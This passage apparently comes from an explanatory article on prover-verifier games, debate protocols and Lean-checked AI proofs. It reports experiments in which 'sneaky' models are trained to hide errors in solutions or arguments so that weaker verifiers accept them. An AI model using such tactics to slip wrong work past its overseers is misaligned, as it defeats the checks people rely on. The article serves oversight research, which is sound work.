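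Here a small model checks a larger one, as in OpenAI's experiment, but the solver's weights never change, so it doesn't learn to write more clearly. Chen and colleagues describe the 2024 method as improving legibility but reducing performance. They didn't test their own solutions or critiques on people. They present their method as needing no manual labelling of steps, but the first critic learned from about 21,800 critiques that they had filtered using human labels.

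### Hiding errors in whole solutions

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the adversary writes an entire wrong solution. A single model, Qwen3-4B, plays both sides under different prompts. As "Sneaky", it writes the wrong solution, and as "Diagnosis", it compares that solution with the correct answer and reports what is wrong. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, then tries to repair the solution using the report.

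Sneaky's reward depends more on being wrong than on being convincing. If a wrong solution is properly laid out and of reasonable length, the formulas give Sneaky about 0.61 when Diagnosis catches the error and the third model repairs it, and about 0.99 when both fail. A correct solution never gets Sneaky more than 0.05. This reward satisfies the role condition in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, as did the correctness-gated reward that worked poorly for OpenAI. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the same problem, a drift into recognisable styles, occurred here.

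They compared the resulting errors with errors from two other kinds of training, using 94 test problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics. The first kind, a version of the 2024 method, replaced Diagnosis with a rater. The second rewarded wrong answers without any adversary. Five language models then tried to diagnose and correct the errors.

| Training | Errors the models failed to correct | Kinds of error |
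|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 56.2% | 92.6% had neither of the obvious flaws |
| Rater | 38.5% | 94.6% contained an explicit mistake or gave the error away |
| No adversary | 27.4% | 31.9% had correct reasoning and a changed final answer |

Zou and colleagues attribute the ranking to the obvious flaws, but that explanation doesn't fit the last two rows. Nearly all the rater's errors had an obvious flaw, compared with nearly half of the errors from training without an adversary, yet the rater's errors were harder to correct. Something else must matter too, perhaps where the error falls or how much of the solution depends on it.

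The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's procedure. The rater was a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model meant to fool it, and the training, as described, never updates the rater on the errors it missed. OpenAI used a far smaller verifier and retrained it every round.

The Diagnosis role produced more useful results. Across GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath, the five models corrected between 36% and 53% of Hide and Seek's errors when they used their own diagnoses, and between 66% and 70% when they used the trained model's. GPT-4o improved most, from 35.6% to 67.0%. But Diagnosis had trained on errors from this same adversary, which gave it an advantage over models that had not. It is also given the correct answer. A report that states the answer would help the repair a great deal, and the reward wouldn't discourage this unless its formatting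 rules do.

Zou and colleagues say they are assessing whether the diagnoses help humans find errors, but no person read the diagnoses. They measured the correction rates and GPT-4o's preferences between diagnoses. On NuminaMath, GPT-4o called most comparisons a tie.

### Questioning a prover about code

In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, the prover argues about a program it did not write. They took problems from APPS, a set of Python programming challenges with human solutions, and had GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one of two correct solutions to each problem. They kept the altered program if it was still valid Python but failed at least one test, which left 4,877 problems, each with one correct and one faulty program. The median change was seven characters.

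GPT-4o played the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program was correct, given a 50% chance of a bug. In the main question-and-answer protocol, one prover argued for accepting the program whether or not it worked. The protocol had no separate helpful and sneaky roles, so it was closer to the 2021 game than to OpenAI's.

Both models went through eight rounds of *expert iteration*, in which each model trains on the conversations that earned it a reward. The table compares four protocols with a verifier trained on its own.

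| Protocol | Exchange | Change in the verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| adp | One prover sends one message | Modest gain |
| debate | Two provers argue opposite sides over several rounds | Modest gain |
| nip | Verifier questions one prover over several rounds | Gain of about 11% |
| mnip | Verifier questions two provers who cannot confer | Gain of about 11% |

Asking questions therefore helped more than reading a single message, as the theory of many-round proofs gives reason to hope. Verifiers in the two questioning protocols had lower false negative rates, meaning they rejected fewer correct programs, so at least part of the gain was in completeness. The prover's answers may have helped verifiers accept good code more than they helped them reject bad code, which is understandable because the prover's task was to get every program accepted.

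Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged all ten times. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier alone, and the one in which the verifier questions two provers did best. This measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, because rerunning a verifier that is occasionally right about a difficult program can improve its results.

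The solo verifier was a weak baseline. It tended to reject programs from the start, and expert iteration made this worse because the verifier learned only from its correct verdicts, few of which were acceptances. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while the interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little. Much of the protocols' original advantage may therefore have come from a fault in how the solo verifier was learning. The change also reduced the number of programs that each protocol always misjudged, and debate did especially well.

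The same reluctance had appeared in debate. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that arguing against a program is easier than defending it, because the debater arguing against it has to show only one bug, while the other has to defend every line.

This training doesn't affect how the code is written. Human programmers wrote the programs, apart from the planted bugs, and Hammond and Adam-Day removed all the comments, which help readers. The prover learned to write short answers to a language model's questions, but nobody tested whether those answers would help a programmer find the bug.

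### A searcher with evidence the generator will use

Search systems have a similar division of labour. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher to retrieve Wikipedia passages and a generator to answer the question from them, or abstain if they don't contain enough information. Each is rewarded based on what it could reasonably have done.

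| Passages | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

The searcher earns a reward only for sufficient passages that the generator uses instead of abstaining. This partly preserves the 2024 idea, because one model has to produce output that another model can judge. But the generator can learn to abstain too often, since abstaining earns a reward more easily than answering from difficult passages. Park and colleagues counter this by adding three irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence and training the generator to answer anyway.

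They compare this with a game between a generator, a helpful searcher and a *sneaky searcher*, which appears only in their mathematics. The sneaky searcher finds evidence that is sufficient but so hard to use that the generator wrongly rejects it. It therefore attacks completeness, unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover, which attacks soundness.

In this game, evidence has a difficulty from 0 to 1, and the generator commits to accepting everything up to a threshold θ. The helpful searcher then chooses the easiest evidence and the sneaky one the hardest. The generator's payoff is

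*U*(θ) = α(1 − θ) + β + γ*c* · [θ = 1]

where α, β and γ are the weights on insufficient, easy and hard evidence, *c* is the chance of a correct answer from the hardest sufficient evidence, and the bracket is 1 if θ = 1 and 0 otherwise. Raising θ only loses reward until it reaches 1, so the best threshold is either 0, which pays α + β, or 1, which pays β + γ*c*. Suppose α is 1 and *c* is 0.5. If γ is 1, the generator accepts only the easiest evidence. If γ is 3, it accepts everything.

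"Everything" includes all the insufficient evidence, so the equilibrium can reward a generator that never abstains. A verifier that behaved this way would be complete but entirely unsound. When the adversary attacks only one kind of error, the best defence may be to commit the other kind. In the 2024 theorem, by contrast, the equilibrium verifier separates right from wrong.

The method modestly improved accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 47.2% across seven sets of factual questions, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier methods. Without the added passages, the average fell to 44.6%. In the main experiments, one model played both roles, so the generator was not a weaker verifier. A simple text match counted passages as sufficient if the correct answer appeared in any of them, even by accident. The evaluation measured the accuracy of the searches and answers but did not test whether a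 person could check an answer against the passages.

### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

Researchers don't have to train an adversary to test whether one helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used models without further training to test whether a weaker judge could label a stronger model's answers correctly. Such labels could serve as rewards in later training.

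In *consultancy*, the strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. In this form of debate, the same model also acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the proposal. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

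| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

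The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. Debate therefore mainly improved soundness. For reward labels, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct answers, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for bad reasoning.

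Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The data can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

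Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a preliminary test found no significant benefit from letting the judge ask questions. Questioning worked best in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, but they trained their verifier on the exchanges, and the prover in their single-message protocol was not an independent critic. Models may need to learn how to ask useful questions.

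### Better critics and human readers

These experiments are too few to describe the whole field, but they suggest that later work has mostly kept the adversary and dropped the aim of readable solutions. The translator that Kim and Lee trained is a clear exception, though they didn't test it on people either.

Elasky and colleagues say that prover-verifier games optimize for legible reasoning instead of true conclusions. This understates the role of correctness in the 2024 method, which gave the helpful prover a positive reward only for correct answers. Still, the claim suggests why researchers might see legibility as a separate problem. A critic is also much easier to evaluate than legibility, because researchers can score it on a labelled benchmark without hiring contractors. A better critic can raise a solver's accuracy too.

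Critics might still help people more directly, by pointing out a doubtful step so that a reader can start there instead of reading the whole solution. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. Missing a real flaw may be more dangerous. On the long reasoning in DeltaBench, the final SPC critic missed 47% of the wrong steps, and a reader who skipped the steps it approved would miss them too.

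## Proofs checked by a fixed program, and whether people can read them

The SPC critic and the other trained verifiers learned from examples how to judge solutions, so a prover can exploit whatever the examples failed to teach. For some problems, a programmer can instead write a fixed verifier and prove mathematically that it never accepts a wrong answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model *self-proving* if it gives an answer and then convinces such a verifier that the answer is right.

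### Two divisions and a subtraction

Suppose a prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. The verifier could work this out for itself, but then it wouldn't need a prover. Instead, the prover sends the answer together with the identity 212 − 159 = 53, and the verifier checks three things:

- 212 ÷ 53 = 4, with no remainder.
- 159 ÷ 53 = 3, with no remainder.
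- 212 − 159 is indeed 53.

The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The subtraction shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so can't be larger than 53.

A false claim about the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can't pass. If the prover claims 51, dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If the prover claims 1, both divisions work, but it must also find a multiple of 212 and a multiple of 159 that add up to 1. None exist, because every such sum is a multiple of 53.

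Other pairs of numbers may need larger multiples, so in general the prover sends two whole numbers *a* and *b*, and the verifier checks that *a* × 212 + *b* × 159 equals the claimed answer. Suitable values of *a* and *b* always exist for the right answer and never for a wrong one that passes the divisions. The verifier is therefore complete and perfectly sound, even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. Nobody needs to test this by attacking the verifier, whereas Kirchner and colleagues could only report how long their attackers had failed to fool theirs.

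In Zhang and colleagues' formula for reviewers who may make mistakes, *c* is effectively 1 for a program, because it carries out every check correctly. For the divisor check, *q* is 0, because no false claim passes it.

### Teaching a model to prove its answers

Because the verifier is already sound, training doesn't need a sneaky prover. It only has to teach the model to give right answers with proofs that the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues call the share of problems on which a model does this its *verifiability*. Like accuracy, this is an average, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. But a user who runs the verifier finds out which of the model's answers have a valid proof.

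In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that ended with the verifier accepting. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm can produce these records. Where no efficient method exists, researchers can sometimes choose a solution first and build a problem around it, but the model may then learn patterns specific to the program that built the problems.

In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This method needs no answer key, which removes one of the main restrictions on checkability training. But the model must already produce some proofs that the verifier accepts, so Amit and colleagues used transcript learning first.

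They trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

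After plain transcript learning, the model got almost every answer right but could prove at most a third of them. Verifier feedback helped, but it took over a month on one graphics processor. Training the model to write some steps of Euclid's algorithm before its proof gave the best results and took little more than an hour. A simple program removed these steps before the verifier checked the proof. As in a system with a translator, the model could therefore work in one text and be checked on another, and it lost only about one point of accuracy.

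This is one narrow task, and Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separately trained model for each task. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models, which could write and run code, on 100 tasks with fixed verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 tasks over three runs. Shu and colleagues had included only tasks that Sol could complete when shown a reference solution, so none was out of its reach in principle. Among the 40 tasks that required several rounds of messages, Sol failed eight despite finding the right method. A perfectly sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one if the model makes a mistake in presenting the proof.

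### Seventeen million lines

The divisor check works for only one kind of question. *Lean* is a programming language in which people can state and prove almost any theorem. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. It doesn't search for the proof, so it can be much simpler than the system that found it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

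The proof came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The code has about 17 million lines, which would take about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line.

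Checking it took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after answering four questions. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
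| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

A flaw in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, so the independent checkers matter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran a second kernel, written separately from Lean's, on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. This check found no errors.

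Rubinstein then checked a shortened proof of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November. At the same ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks, though understanding it would take much longer. The kernel accepts both versions, so we can't tell from its acceptance whether a proof is much longer than it needs to be.

A huge formal proof can exist alongside a readable one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper in the 1990s. Anyone who wants to understand that theorem can still study the older proof, but for the Riemann hypothesis, the code came before any readable proof.

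### Checking that the statement is the right one

Since the kernel checks the proof, a person who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to read only the statement and its definitions. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof.

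New research often lacks a ready-made formal statement. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science that one of its models had proved, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the statements people need to read make up only 0.263% of the released code. But those statements contain 218 definitions written specifically for them, including some for which Mathlib had its own version. A reader therefore has to know both the subject and Lean well enough to tell whether each definition has its usual meaning.

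Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A program would need a formal version of the question to compare the statement with, and someone would then have to decide whether that version was right.

The kernel can't detect a misreading of the problem if it is in the Lean statement rather than in the solution. In the problem about Shawna's father, if someone translates "three times as old" into Lean as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, the kernel will accept a flawless proof that he is 75.

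Careful experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. Kallel and El Louadi cite the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space. The theorem bounds the density inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *c* is a constant. A later reader pointed out that the formal version lets *c* differ from one packing to another, though it was meant to be the same for all of them. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, reports a similar problem in OpenAI's later release of more than 700 manuscripts. Some of the formal proofs appear to establish weaker results than the papers state.

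People can also doubt a part of a proof that the kernel has already checked. One of OpenAI's ten results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that, for certain groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. Within a day, a critic argued that OpenAI's groups fail a condition in the conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi present the dispute as one that machine checking couldn't settle, because it concerns the argument that the groups meet the condition. But they also report that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked the disputed argument, and only a faulty definition elsewhere in the statement could leave room for doubt. They identify one definition that may be narrower than the usual one, and a specialist would have to judge whether this matters.

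### Proved, but hard to follow

OpenAI also published a manuscript for people to read, which its staff prepared with the model's help. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of the manuscript's ten chapters from their own review project. No confirmed error in a main result remained. The reviews varied in depth, and some reviewers may have used AI, so the 18 favourable reviews do not amount to 18 independent verifications.

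The eighth chapter is the clearest example of a proof that passed a machine check but whose written version a human reviewer couldn't verify. It proves an inequality from Ehrhart's volume conjecture, and the Lean version has no unproved steps. Yet one specialist reviewer called for major revision because parts of the written argument were too compressed to verify independently. The reviewer didn't claim that the result was false.

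In the sixth chapter, a reviewer mistakenly objected to a formula because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol. The printed formula gave the probability of failure, but without the bar it gave the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they looked at the original. A Lean proof avoids this problem because the checker works from the same code that states the theorem.

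A short proof that anyone can check may explain very little. To show that 46 and 39 have no common divisor above 1, a prover can write −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. A reader can confirm the arithmetic in a few seconds, but the equation doesn't show how the prover found −11 and 13 or how to find such numbers for another pair.

Mathematicians care about this because they use proofs to learn methods as well as facts. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes verification as one stage in a longer process. Someone must also explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians must absorb it into their own work, and the result should eventually reach textbooks in its most natural form. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann hypothesis proof arrived, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain.

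### A weak verifier that is unlike a person

Lean's kernel is in one sense a very weak verifier, since it can't find a proof or judge whether an approach is promising. But it can check every step of a proof with millions of steps. A prover whose proofs only have to pass the kernel's check gains nothing by being brief, putting the main idea first or leaving out detours. Human readers need all three because their time and memory are limited.

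This suggests that checkability for a weak verifier should also help people only if the verifier finds the same kinds of text difficult as they do. OpenAI's small verifier had learned from human writing, which may be why solutions written for it remained readable. The kernel provides far better soundness, but it doesn't put comparable pressure on the model to write readably.

The comparison is only suggestive. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for more than 160 years, and its proof might have been hard to read whatever verifier Alpöge and Claude had used. The proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 also passes a fixed program's check, and a schoolchild can follow it. To isolate the verifier's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same prover on the same problems, one against a proof checker and the other against a small language model, then test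 how well people can follow each set of proofs.

### Writing the readable account afterwards

One reply is that the proof doesn't need to be readable at first. Once a program has established that a theorem is true, people or models can take their time writing an explanation and leave routine details to the formal version.

Mathematicians have already condensed some AI proofs into versions that people can read. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians posted a short version the same day, having verified it themselves. In August, Claude proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the predicted line, where the previous proven figure was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report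 in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that Claude wrote about 31 million tokens in the process, which mathematicians then condensed into a readable argument.

The full proof of the hypothesis has been harder to understand. By 22 November, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, but it still assumes thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

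A later explanation also needs to be checked separately. It can contain a false step even though the theorem is true, and readers who already trust the theorem may be less likely to notice. Fluent writing can make such errors even harder to notice. Tao observes that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly, and that heavy polishing removes the awkward passages that would signal where to slow down.

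Lean can help here if the writer also states each main step of the explanation formally and proves it. People would then only have to compare each sentence with its formal version, which is much less work than reading the whole proof. The formal steps could also provide data for a new kind of checkability training, in which a sneaky prover inserts a false step into an explanation and a small language model tries to find it. Many of the labels could come from proving or disproving the steps in Lean, and training against the small model would still push the prover to write clearly.
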